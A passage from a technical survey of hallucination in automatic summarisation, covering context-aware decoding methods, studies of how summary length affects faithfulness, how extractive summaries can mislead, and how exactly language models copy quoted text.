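The method raised the automatic factuality scores of all eight models that Shi and colleagues tested. For LLaMA 30B, the score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. Only the decoding changed, so decoding caused the gains. But the baseline picked at random among the more likely words, which can itself introduce errors. The method adds relatively little computation for long sources, because the second calculation leaves the source out. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives a formula by which a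 1,000-token source with a 20-token request and 50 tokens already written would need about 7 percent more computation for the next token.

In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found that a fixed α over-corrects when the source and the model's knowledge already agree. On one set of trivia questions, a fixed α cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 86 to 40 percent. AdaCAD sets α separately for each token, according to how much the source changes the model's predictions. On dialogue summaries, it scored 4.2 points higher than always taking the most probable token, and 2.2 points higher than context-aware decoding with a fixed α. The original fixed-α method therefore gained only about two points over the stronger baseline of always taking the most probable token.

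*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which a supplied text leads a model to get a question wrong that it could answer correctly without it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60 percent of one set of questions correctly on its own, but only 36 percent after reading passages with a misleading detail, such as a year close to the correct one. GPT-5.2 also lost accuracy on tests of this kind. Stored knowledge therefore doesn't always override the supplied text, and in summarisation users want the model to follow that text.

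Their method usually chooses between the predictions made with and without the source instead of blending them. If the source barely changes the prediction and the model is confident without the source, the method uses the prediction made without it. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the source if one word is clearly ahead. It subtracts one prediction from the other only in the remaining cases, which made up 1 to 2 percent of tokens in their question-answering tests.

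These scores come from an automatic measure of how well the source supports each dialogue summary. CoCoA, a 2025 method, adjusts the subtraction according to the model's confidence.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Fixed α | AdaCAD | CoCoA | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 68.9 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 61.5 | 71.0 |

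Switching scored best or tied for best in every row, but it gained only two to four points over ordinary decoding. For Ministral, a small open model released in late 2025, two of the subtraction methods made the summaries less faithful. If stored expectations were the main cause of its errors, subtracting them should have helped. Some of the errors may instead come from misreading the source, which adjusting for background knowledge would not correct.

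All of these methods also need the model's scores for every candidate token, with and without the source. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run theirs on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI doesn't expose those scores, so only the developer of such a model could use this kind of decoding.

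## Does hallucination grow as the requested summary gets longer?

Most people who use a summariser can't change its training or decoding, but they can choose the summary's length. Whether a longer summary is less faithful depends on whether we measure the chance of at least one error, the share of claims that are wrong, or how much less faithful the later parts are than the earlier ones. The chance of at least one error rises with length as a matter of arithmetic, but the other two effects have to be tested by experiment.

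### More claims, more chances of an error

Suppose a model gets 2 percent of its claims wrong and the errors fall independently. The chance that a summary of n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as before, so

- for 5 claims, 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 percent
- for 40 claims, 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55.4 percent

The longer summary gives the model eight times as many chances to make a mistake, even though its error rate per claim is the same. To bring the risk of at least one error in 40 claims back down to 9.6 percent, that rate would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.25 percent.

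The chance that a summary contains an error rises less with length if errors cluster in certain source texts. Suppose a fifth of source texts are confusing, and the model gets 10 percent of its claims about them wrong and none of its claims about the rest. Its average error rate is still 2 percent. A five-claim summary has an 8 percent chance of containing an error and a 40-claim summary about 20 percent, because four-fifths of summaries contain no errors at any length.

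In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a length limit reduced the rate of unfaithful summaries from 9.0 to 5.6 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 1.2 to 1.0 percent for ALLaM, an Arabic model. The paper acknowledges that a shorter summary has fewer tokens in which an error can occur, so the reductions may not mean that the models were less prone to error at a given length. For Jais-70B, another model built for Arabic, the limit raised the rate from 15.7 to 18.2 percent. Fewer chances of error can't explain that increase, so a length limit doesn't reliably help every model.

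### Short and long summaries compared

The most detailed study of the other two claims is *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* by Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025). They tested GPT-4o mini and three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Their main experiments used Wikipedia text of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For each source length, they asked for a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to 30 percent of the source's length, which meant 1,600 to 2,000 words for an 8,000-token source.

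To score a summary, a program split each sentence into atomic claims and compared every claim with the source, one source sentence at a time. HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, estimated how strongly each source sentence supported the claim, and the claim kept its best result:

score(claim) = max over source sentences d of Entail(claim, d)

The researchers then cut each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores within each part. Each result is an average entailment score between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 30 percent of the claims were false.

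The paper's appendix gives the five scores for every model and source length. Below are each model's scores averaged over the eight source lengths. The fall is the average score for the first four parts minus the score for the last part.

| Model | Average score, short summaries | Average score, long summaries | Fall in the last part, short | Fall in the last part, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
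| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Three of the four models scored lower on long summaries, most clearly GPT-4o mini. This is some evidence that a larger share of claims is wrong in longer summaries, but the differences are small, and Mistral scored slightly higher on long summaries.

The evidence that long summaries get worse towards the end is stronger. In those by Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, the last of the five parts almost always scored lowest. For example, GPT-4o mini's long summaries of 8,000-token sources scored 0.76 in the first part and 0.61 in the last. The pattern extended beyond Wikipedia to Llama's long summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports, where the last part scored lower than the average of the first four at every source length.

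Mistral was the exception. At six of the eight source lengths, the last part of its long summaries scored at least as well as the average of the rest. Its short summaries, though, usually got worse at the end.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the weak ending is worse in long summaries. They base this partly on graphs of scores by sentence number, where long summaries of 8,000-token sources drop below 0.6 at around the 45th sentence. The averages in the table support their conclusion for Llama and Qwen. But the fall was slightly larger in short summaries for GPT-4o mini, and it nearly disappeared in long ones for Mistral. A weak ending therefore seems common at both lengths, and it's less clear that asking for more text makes it worse.

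The models also wrote much less than requested. For 7,000-token sources, the four models averaged between 751 and 925 words when prompted for 1,400 to 1,750. When asked for long summaries, they often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs. The researchers discarded those summaries and scored only ones of comparable length, so the results cover only long summaries without this repetition.

### How far the scores can be trusted

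Yang and colleagues call the fall in the last part "sensitivity" and define it as the difference between the last part's score and the average of the first four. Taken in that order, the subtraction gives a negative number for a weak ending, but they describe positive values as the sign of one. In their tables they subtract the last part's score from the average, which does give positive values. A table of Llama results in the main text also contains the figures that the appendix lists for GPT-4o mini. Neither slip changes the general finding, since the appendix shows a weak ending for both models.

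A more serious limitation is that the method checks a claim against one source sentence at a time, so it may give a low score to a faithful claim that combines information from several. In the swimming pool story, one sentence reports a vote to close the pool, and the next says that repairs to "the roof" would have cost £2 million. A summary could fairly claim that the pool's roof needed £2 million of repairs, but neither sentence supports that claim alone, because the first doesn't mention a roof and the second doesn't mention a pool.

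This could matter most at the end of a summary, where writers often draw points together. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to end summaries with one or two takeaway points. If GPT-4o mini does the same, a closing generalisation could fill most of the last fifth of a 170-word summary but only a small part of the last fifth of a 900-word one. That would explain why GPT-4o mini's scores fell slightly more in short summaries, though not why Llama's and Qwen's fell more in long ones. Checking each claim against the whole source would show how much of the fall is real.

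A separate measure of overall faithfulness did not steadily decline as the summaries grew. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check each sentence of Llama's long summaries for errors. The summaries scored 83.3 percent for 1,000-token sources and 86.8 percent for 8,000-token ones, with a low of 78.9 percent at 3,000. The requested length grew about eightfold over that range, but the source grew in proportion, so longer summaries also had more material to draw on. The result is evidence against the idea that length alone makes a summary unfaithful, but it doesn't show what happens when someone requests a longer summary of the same source.

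### Why might the ending be worse?

All summaries may get less faithful towards the end because writers put the main points first. To test this, Yang and colleagues applied the same scoring to longer human-written reference summaries from CNN/Daily Mail. The human summaries' scores dipped around the middle and then recovered, while scores for Llama's summaries of similar articles fell below 0.6 in the final part. So summaries don't inevitably become less faithful towards the end. However, CNN/Daily Mail references are bullet-point highlights, which don't need a general conclusion, so human-written essay-style summaries would be a better match for what the models wrote.

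Yang and colleagues also compared the models' attention weights. In Llama, the average weights for the last sentence of the summary were nearly four times as high as for the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, which mostly avoided the drop in faithfulness at the end, the weights for all three were similar. The researchers take this to mean that Llama increasingly attends to its own summary instead of the source.

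Some shift of this kind is inevitable, because the summary preceding each new sentence grows from almost nothing to hundreds of words. This growth doesn't explain why the two models differ, since their long summaries were about the same length. But the comparison rests mainly on two models that differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not change the attention weights to see whether errors changed too.

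They did try four remedies, each on long summaries of 7,000-token Wikipedia sources:

| Method | Average of the first four parts | Last part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| BooookScore, which summarises chunks of the source and merges the results | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| MInference, which computes only some of the attention weights | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| LongWriter, a version of Llama with further training on long outputs | 0.77 | 0.70 |
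| AdaCAD, the adaptive form of context-aware decoding | 0.80 | 0.64 |

BooookScore almost removed the drop in faithfulness near the end of long summaries. It divides the source into chunks of 2,048 tokens, so the model summarises several short texts instead of one long one. Yang and colleagues point out that this only works around the problem, since the model still can't write a long summary directly from a long source without the drop.

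AdaCAD improved the first four parts more than any other method did, but it did not improve the last. It works by reducing the influence of words that the model would expect without the source. If those expectations were the main cause of the low scores at the end, AdaCAD should have raised those scores too. The cause is probably something else, such as misread details or closing generalisations that the scoring method penalises.

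### Other evidence on later sentences

Human annotators have found a similar pattern in a fine-tuned sequence-to-sequence model. For *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) trained LED, a relative of BART for long inputs, to summarise patients' hospital stays. Six clinicians checked 29 of its summaries against the patients' notes, judging individual items such as diagnoses, medications and follow-up plans.

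Eighteen percent of the items contained a mistake, and the error rate was higher for later sentences. Most of the mistakes were wrong details about things in the notes, and only 4 percent of all items did not appear in the notes at all. If errors were independent, an 18 percent error rate would leave almost no 27-item summary free of errors.

Length may not be the cause of the rise. Hospital summaries begin with the patient's history, move on to procedures and end with instructions for after discharge, which may be harder to get right wherever they appear. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that either this change of topic or a limitation of the decoder could explain the trend.

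Belem and colleagues asked five language models for bullet-point summaries of what up to ten documents said about a chosen topic. Later points were generally less likely to match the points that the documents had been written to contain. The trend was reversed over the first three points, because broad opening remarks lowered the accuracy. This looks like the pattern in long Wikipedia summaries, but the errors were mostly of a different type. The researchers examined over 700 points by hand and found that most of the faulty ones were off-topic, redundant or too general. In the news summaries, fabrications made up at most 9 percent of any model's errors.

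These results suggest that models run out of useful content before they start to hallucinate. Cutting each summary to its first five points was the best of four simple remedies, but it improved the balance between accuracy and coverage by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The same experiments show that a shorter summary can be worse. When the prompt asked only for points that several documents shared, the models wrote less, but the proportion of faulty points rose by an average of 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Fewer points met the stricter request, but the models didn't cut enough and often included points that only one document had made.

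### Biographies written without a source

Most of these studies measure where errors occur, or change the source and the summary together. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed only the requested length, but it tested biographies that GPT-4o wrote from memory. The biographies covered 183 people, with requested lengths of about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. A program split each biography into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia didn't support. This method agreed with human judges on 89 percent of a sample of 786 claims.

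The share of correct claims fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

If a 500-word biography contains five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it would have five times as many errors at the same error rate. But the error rate also rose from 5.5 to 9.5 percent, a factor of about 1.7, so the longer biography would contain between eight and nine times as many false claims. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of claims rather than the higher error rate.

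Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations for the rising error rate.

The researchers first tested whether one error leads to others. If a claim was wrong, the next was slightly more likely to be wrong too, with a correlation of about 0.1, but claims further on showed no such effect. They then made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The sentences that followed were 91.2 percent correct, compared with 90.8 percent after the original opening, so early errors did not spread through the text.

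The next experiment tested whether a model becomes less accurate after it has already written a lot of text. GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, then 200 words on their career. The career section was about 92.5 percent correct regardless of the first section's length. This is evidence against a general effect of output length on accuracy. It doesn't rule out the attention explanation for summaries, because the model had no source text to attend to in this experiment.

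The last test examined whether the model runs out of reliable facts. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. The researchers combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in the same total number of words. The 200-word texts were more accurate for every pair of topics, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and personal life, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 85.4 percent.

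Zhao and colleagues conclude that exhaustion is the main cause. A model first uses the facts it assigns the highest confidence, and a longer request then pushes it towards details it has learned less well. The experiments support this explanation better than the other two, though they used only one model and could not directly measure what it had learned.

One of their own examples fits less well. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly says he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, while its 100-word version gives February 2010, so the model hadn't obviously run out of facts about the appointment.

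### Can a summary run out of facts?

None of these studies directly tested what happens when a model runs out of source facts while writing a summary, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a source contains ten facts and someone asks for a summary with 15 claims. After using all ten facts, the model still has five claims to write. If it fills the gap with outside information, a third of the summary is unsupported. At 20 claims, half would be. With only eight claims to write, the model would not need to add anything.

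People rarely ask for a summary long enough to exhaust its source, because they normally want it to be much shorter. The long summaries in Yang and colleagues' experiments were at most 30 percent of the source's length, so they can't have used up everything in their sources. Summarising also differs from writing a biography from memory, because the facts a model recalls about a person range from certain to very doubtful, whereas a minor detail in a source is as available as a major one. A summariser might run out of important points, but it could then move on to minor details without becoming less faithful.

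A model can also stop early, repeat itself or restate a point in general terms instead of inventing content. The models that wrote 751 to 925 words when asked for at least 1,400 mostly stopped early, and some repeated whole paragraphs, which makes their responses poor but not hallucinated.

However, models often write a summary even when the source contains nothing relevant. Belem and colleagues asked models for summaries on topics the documents didn't discuss, and told them to reply "No insights found" if a topic was missing. GPT-4o still wrote a summary up to 44 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79 percent. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining 71 percent of the time on news articles. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may decline more often.

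*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model answered questions from supplied passages. It kept the passages and the model the same and compared the length of answers with their faithfulness, as judged by GPT-5.1. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs, longer answers were clearly less faithful (correlation −0.56). On two collections whose questions require several passages, the correlations were about −0.25 and not statistically significant. A question about one paragraph usually needs only a few words in reply, so the model has to find extra content to write a long answer. That would fit the exhaustion explanation, though the experiment didn't test it.

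Exhaustion therefore seems most likely to matter when the source is very short or says little about the requested topic. For example, it would probably affect a 300-word summary of the four-sentence swimming pool story, but not a two-page summary of a 60-page report.

### Forcing Pegasus or BART to keep writing

A prompted language model may stop before reaching a requested 1,400 words, but a minimum-length setting can force a sequence-to-sequence model to continue by giving the end marker zero probability until the summary is long enough. Suppose a Pegasus model fine-tuned on XSum has written one sentence and gives the end marker a probability of 0.95. With the marker blocked, the model has to continue with a token from the remaining 0.05 of probability, at a point where its training summaries nearly always ended.

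Setting a minimum summary length should be a strong test of whether length causes hallucination, because the model has to keep generating text past the point where it would otherwise stop. Hallucination might not increase, though, since the model could repeat itself or copy more of the source instead. A search found no experiments that varied the minimum length for Pegasus or BART and then measured faithfulness.

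Several studies come close to testing this. *STRONG* (2023) varies the minimum length of summaries of legal opinions, but reports ROUGE scores rather than faithfulness. ROUGE fell at 512 tokens, probably because few human summaries in the dataset were that long. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025) describes a version of BART with length control, whose faithfulness scores on CNN/Daily Mail were closer than ordinary BART's to those of the human references. However, its summaries also matched the references in length, so the model never had to write longer summaries than it was trained to write.

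*How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) tested BART and Pegasus on long documents. Annotators found factual errors in 35 percent of summaries of scientific papers and 81 percent of summaries of government reports. Pegasus made fewer errors than BART in most comparisons. All the models had the same output length of 512 tokens, so we can't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the documents. Adams and colleagues also kept their length settings fixed, with a minimum of 64 tokens and a beam search setting that favours longer outputs.

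### Longer sources are a different matter

Long sources often have long summaries, but source length and summary length can affect faithfulness differently. The short summaries in Yang and colleagues' study help separate the two effects, because the requested length stayed at 100 to 200 words while the source grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Average scores rose by about 0.04 to 0.06 for three of the models and stayed the same for Llama. The scoring method may account for the rise, since a longer source gives each claim more sentences to match by chance. Still, the results give no sign that longer sources made these summaries worse.

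Some of the ten models tested on FaithBench, the collection of difficult passages, hallucinated more on shorter passages, the opposite of what Bao and colleagues expected. In a random sample of the hallucinations from short passages, the researchers found that models had often added information that was hard to verify even from outside sources. Exhaustion would predict this, though a short passage may also leave out context that a model then tries to supply.

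For most of the models, the proportion of hallucinations that annotators called unwanted also fell as passages got longer. The proportions of benign and questionable ones rose for some models and fell for others. Few FaithBench passages are longer than 400 words, so these trends can't be extended to reports or books. Bao and colleagues also plotted hallucination against summary length but drew no conclusion from it. Each model tends to write summaries of a different length, so comparing summaries by length partly compares the models.

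Vectara's newer leaderboard showed more hallucination on longer articles, but those articles were often more complex too, and they allowed longer summaries because the limit was a fifth of the article's length. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to keep the article fixed, vary only the requested length, and check each claim against the whole article.

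## Why can extraction not invent a fact, and how can it still mislead?

A model that writes a biography without a source text may start generating unsupported details once it runs out of facts it learned well in training. An extractive summariser can't do this because it only copies sentences from the source. For a longer summary, it copies more sentences until none are left. Extractive methods differ only in how they choose the sentences.

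### Three ways to choose sentences

The simplest method, Lead-3, takes the first three sentences of the source. It works well for news because journalists put the main points first.

TextRank, which Mihalcea and Tarau, in *TextRank*, introduced in 2004, looks for sentences that have a lot in common with the rest of the text. It starts by measuring the similarity of every pair of sentences:

similarity(i, j) = (words that i and j share) / (log length of i + log length of j)

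The division keeps long sentences from winning just because they contain more words. Each sentence then gets a score that depends on the scores of the others. In its simplest form,

score(i) = Σⱼ [similarity(i, j) / Σₖ similarity(j, k)] × score(j)

The program starts by giving each sentence an arbitrary score. It then divides each sentence's score among the others in proportion to how similar they are to it, and repeats this until the scores stop changing. A sentence therefore ranks highly if it resembles other high-ranking sentences.

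Suppose a text has three sentences, with similarities of 0.5 between A and B, 0.3 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C. B's similarities add up to 0.6, so B passes five-sixths of its score to A and one-sixth to C. C's add up to 0.4, so it passes three-quarters to A and a quarter to B. The scores settle in the proportions 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For A, the check is

5/6 × 0.6 + 3/4 × 0.4 = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8

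A one-sentence summary would therefore be A. In this form, the repeated calculation just gives each sentence a score equal to its total similarity to the others. The published method also includes damping, which multiplies the sum by 0.85 and adds 0.15. That gives scores of 1.30, 0.99 and 0.71, which are slightly closer together but in the same order.

In the swimming pool story, if we ignore common words such as "the", only the first and last sentences share a word ("pool"). They score 1.00 each and the other two score 0.15 each, so a two-sentence summary would include the council's vote and the closing date but not the £2 million roof.

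Mihalcea and Tarau tested TextRank on 567 news articles, using 100-word summaries. Its ROUGE-1 score was 47.1, only about a point above the 46.0 for copying the start of each article.

A trained classifier learns from examples which sentences to keep. In BERTSum, which *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) describes, the pre-trained model BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Further layers let the sentences influence each other's numbers, and a last step converts the result for sentence i, written hᵢ, into a probability:

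pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets the weights w and b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1; for example, a z of 2 becomes 0.88 and a z of −2 becomes 0.12. The program then copies the sentences with the highest probabilities. *Fine-tune BERT for Extractive Summarization* (2019), which describes an earlier version, also tested the last step without the extra layers.

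The classifier needs training articles with every sentence labelled 1 (keep) or 0 (leave out). Human-written reference summaries don't provide these labels, because people mostly use their own words. Researchers usually have a program look for the source sentences that together get the highest ROUGE score against the reference, and label those 1. They call this selection an oracle, because it relies on a reference summary that no summariser would have in real use.

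### The argument for safety

An extractive summariser that chooses three sentences from a source of 30 has 4,060 possible outputs, all made up entirely of the source's own sentences. An abstractive model that writes 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000²⁰ possible outputs, or about 10⁹⁴, and gives each of them some probability, however small. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and the source supports very few of the readable ones.

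Extraction is safe because the set of sentences it can choose from contains no invented ones. The size of the numbers above is not the reason, since a good abstractive model also concentrates nearly all its probability on a tiny fraction of the possible texts. A badly trained decoder can write "Nigel Goldsmith", but the worst a classifier with random weights can do is pick the wrong sentences.

The full argument has three steps:

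1. Every sentence in the summary is also in the source.
2. Anyone who accepts the source accepts each of its sentences.
3. The source therefore entails the summary.

This is true only if a sentence means the same in the summary as it did in the source, and often it doesn't. These invented additions to the swimming pool story show three ways the meaning can change.

| Source | Sentences copied | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
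|---|---|---|
| Ann Reed proposed closing the pool. Joan Platt spoke against it. She received a standing ovation. | First and third | The audience applauded Reed |
| The council offered the swimming club £5,000. The club accepted. The council also offered it evening sessions at a school pool. But the club declined. | First and fourth | The club turned down the money |
| A leaflet made several accusations about the sale of the site. Two councillors had taken money from the developer. | Second | The councillors took a bribe |

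The extracts all read smoothly, so nothing would alert a reader that they are misleading. In the last example, the source reports an accusation without endorsing it, but the extract states it as fact.

Sentences often depend on their context. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, asked annotators whether sentences from Wikipedia could be understood on their own. Only about 30 percent could be understood unchanged. About 60 percent needed small edits, such as replacing a pronoun with a name or removing a "therefore", and roughly 10 percent depended too much on their surroundings to be fixed that way. One sentence about "their best result thus far", for example, doesn't name the team (Croatia) or the competition (the football World Cup). The sample left out the opening sentence of each page, which is usually easier to understand alone. But a pilot study found that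 news was substantially harder than Wikipedia.

A summary may also include the sentence that explains the pronoun, so these figures don't mean that 70 percent of extracted sentences mislead. Finding out how often extracts mislead requires checking whole summaries.

### Five kinds of problem

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, did this for 16 extractive systems, each summarising the same 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Two annotators independently labelled all 1,600 summaries, then discussed their disagreements. They read each summary as a continuous text because readers would.

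One article reports that most people who try to climb Mount Everest don't reach the top but do leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind. The article says "that's why" an Indian army team plans to climb the mountain and bring some of it down. It later mentions that more than 200 people have died trying to reach the peak. Summaries of this article contained four of the five kinds of problem. The example of the fifth kind comes from an article about an eating contest.

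| Problem | Example | Summaries affected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference: a word such as "that" or "she" now refers to something else | Without the sentences about rubbish, "That's why" makes the climbers' failures the reason for the army's trip | 3.9 |
| Incomplete coreference: it is no longer clear what such a word refers to | A summary opens with "That's why" | 15.4 |
| Incorrect discourse: sentences or fragments now have a false connection | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash" | 1.1 |
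| Incomplete discourse: a linking word or fragment has lost the text it needs | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7 |
| Other misleading information | A summary leaves out the winner of a steak-eating contest, so the football players and wrestlers she beat seem to have won | 4.9 |

In total, 484 summaries (30.3 percent) had at least one problem. A summary counted under the last heading only if both annotators found it misleading. They agreed on 79 of the 149 summaries that at least one of them found misleading.

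Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse count as failures of entailment under Zhang and colleagues' definitions. These two errors affected at most 81 summaries, or about 5 percent. In the other cases, the source still supports the copied text, but a reader may be confused or get the wrong impression. Every sentence in the eating contest summary is true. The source describes a contest that "wasn't even close", but the extract omits Molly Schuyler, who won it by eating three 72-ounce steaks.

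The boundary between the categories isn't always clear, though. Another article covers the birth of five girls to the Busby family in Texas. Early reports called them the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States, but the article corrects this, citing a set born in San Antonio in 1959. One summary copied only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang and colleagues class this as incomplete discourse because "born in the U.S." is missing. But the fragment also omits the attribution to early reports, so it states as fact a claim the article shows to be false. The 5 percent figure may therefore be slightly low.

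That summary came from a system that copies parts of sentences. This is riskier than copying whole sentences, because the omitted part may contain a "not" or an "according to".

### The best and worst systems

The next table gives results for some of the systems. The middle column is the average number of problem types per summary, out of five, and the last column shows overlap with the reference summary.

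| System | Problem types per summary | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 0.05 | 13.0 |
| MatchSumm, a trained system | 0.22 | 15.4 |
| TextRank | 0.46 | 11.1 |
| Oracle, whole sentences | 0.63 | 25.1 |
| Oracle, parts of sentences | 1.04 | 33.4 |

Lead-3 did best because the opening of an article is already continuous text. A pronoun in the third sentence usually refers to someone in the first or second. TextRank can choose sentences from anywhere in the article, so it is more likely to separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

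The two oracles did worst, even though they match the human summaries most closely. They select text for the words it shares with the reference, often from the middle of an article, and whether the pieces fit together has little or no effect on the selection. They are two of the 16 systems but account for 29 percent of all the problems, so the overall rate of 30.3 percent overstates the risk from systems that people could use in practice.

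Oracles also commonly provide the labels for training extractive classifiers, so the classifiers may learn to imitate unusually misleading selections. The eight trained systems in the study still did much better than the oracles, with 0.22 to 0.36 problem types per summary. They don't have access to the reference, so they can't choose sentences from the middle of an article to match the reference's exact wording, as the oracles do.

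Detectors built for abstractive summaries mostly miss these problems. FactCC, the classifier that helped choose training sentences for FactPegasus, gave Lead-3 an average score of 1.00 and TextRank 0.96, although people found about nine times as many problem types in TextRank's summaries as in Lead-3's. FactCC was trained on examples in which every source sentence counted as consistent, so it is unlikely to flag a copied one. Zhang and colleagues built their own detector, ExtEval, which checks for linking words without their context and pronouns whose reference has changed. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with the annotators' totals, compared with 0.37 for the best existing measure, but it found only 28 of 60 incorrect coreferences.

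### Is 30 percent as bad as it sounds?

Zhang and colleagues compare their result with two earlier counts of abstractive summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. In the first, about 30 percent of the summaries were not entailed by their source, and in the second, about 42 percent were unfaithful. At first glance, extraction seems to do little or no better than the abstractive summaries in the first count.

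But the 30.3 percent includes unclear pronouns, stray linking words and misleading selections. Abstractive summaries can have these problems too, although counts of their errors usually ignore them. For failures of entailment alone, the rate is about 5 percent for extraction and about 30 percent for abstraction. This comparison is still rough, because different annotators judged different articles.

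The abstractive figures are also old, and extraction's large advantage over early abstractive models may not hold against recent ones. Annotators later found nearly all of Instruct Davinci's summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles faithful, for example. This doesn't prove that Instruct Davinci was safer than extraction, since nobody checked its summaries for the five problems.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a model trained on people's preferences between summaries copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, and its summaries were 95 percent accurate. On another collection, it copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time and was 90 percent accurate. According to the paper, copying a whole sentence "usually leaves [it] true".

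### What copying can't do

An extractive summary can be free of errors and still be poor. Extraction can't combine facts from different sentences, count things (as Pegasus did with the frigates) or replace a list of examples with a general statement.

Extraction also has to take the minor details in a sentence along with the important ones. TextRank's summary of a news story about Hurricane Gilbert included a sentence giving the storm's latitude and longitude at 2 a.m. on Sunday, its distance from Ponce in Puerto Rico, and its distance from Santo Domingo. A person summarising the same story kept only the distance from Santo Domingo and used the space saved to add the storm's speed and wind strength from two other sentences.

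In the swimming pool story, the abstractive summary "A council will shut a swimming pool in March rather than spend £2 million on its roof" has 17 words. An extractive summary with the same information would need three sentences and 35 words. However, the abstractive version is shorter partly because it joins facts with "rather than", a link the source only implies. Joining facts is useful, but the joining words may have no support in the source.

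### Do language models copy exactly when asked?

A language model told to copy sentences still generates its answer token by token, and nothing prevents it from changing a word, so it isn't an extractive summariser in the strict sense. The argument that extraction can't invent a fact applies only if the model copies the sentences exactly.

Older models often did not copy text exactly when told to. Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, told models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to copy text from documents exactly, but the models sometimes left out words, paraphrased or invented text.

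*What Are the Facts?* (2025) gives more detailed figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which extracted descriptions of crimes from Slovak court judgments. Of 100 extracts, 26 matched the source exactly and another 71 were 95 to 99 percent the same, character by character. None was less than 80 percent the same.

A high percentage of text matching the source does not guarantee that an extract is accurate. Changing "£2 million" to "£3 million" in the sentence about the pool's roof alters only one of its 76 characters, so the false version is still 98.7 percent identical to the original.

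The best recent models copy far more reliably. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about medical guidelines and required them to support every claim with an exact quotation. A program compared the quotations with the guidelines. The second column of figures also includes quotations with small formatting differences and quotations shortened with an ellipsis. The last column gives the share of all claims that had an acceptable quotation and that another language model judged to be supported in every detail by their quotations.

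| Model | Exact quotations (%) | Exact or nearly exact (%) | Claims fully supported by their quotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 66.2 | 13.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 69.0 | 24.9 |

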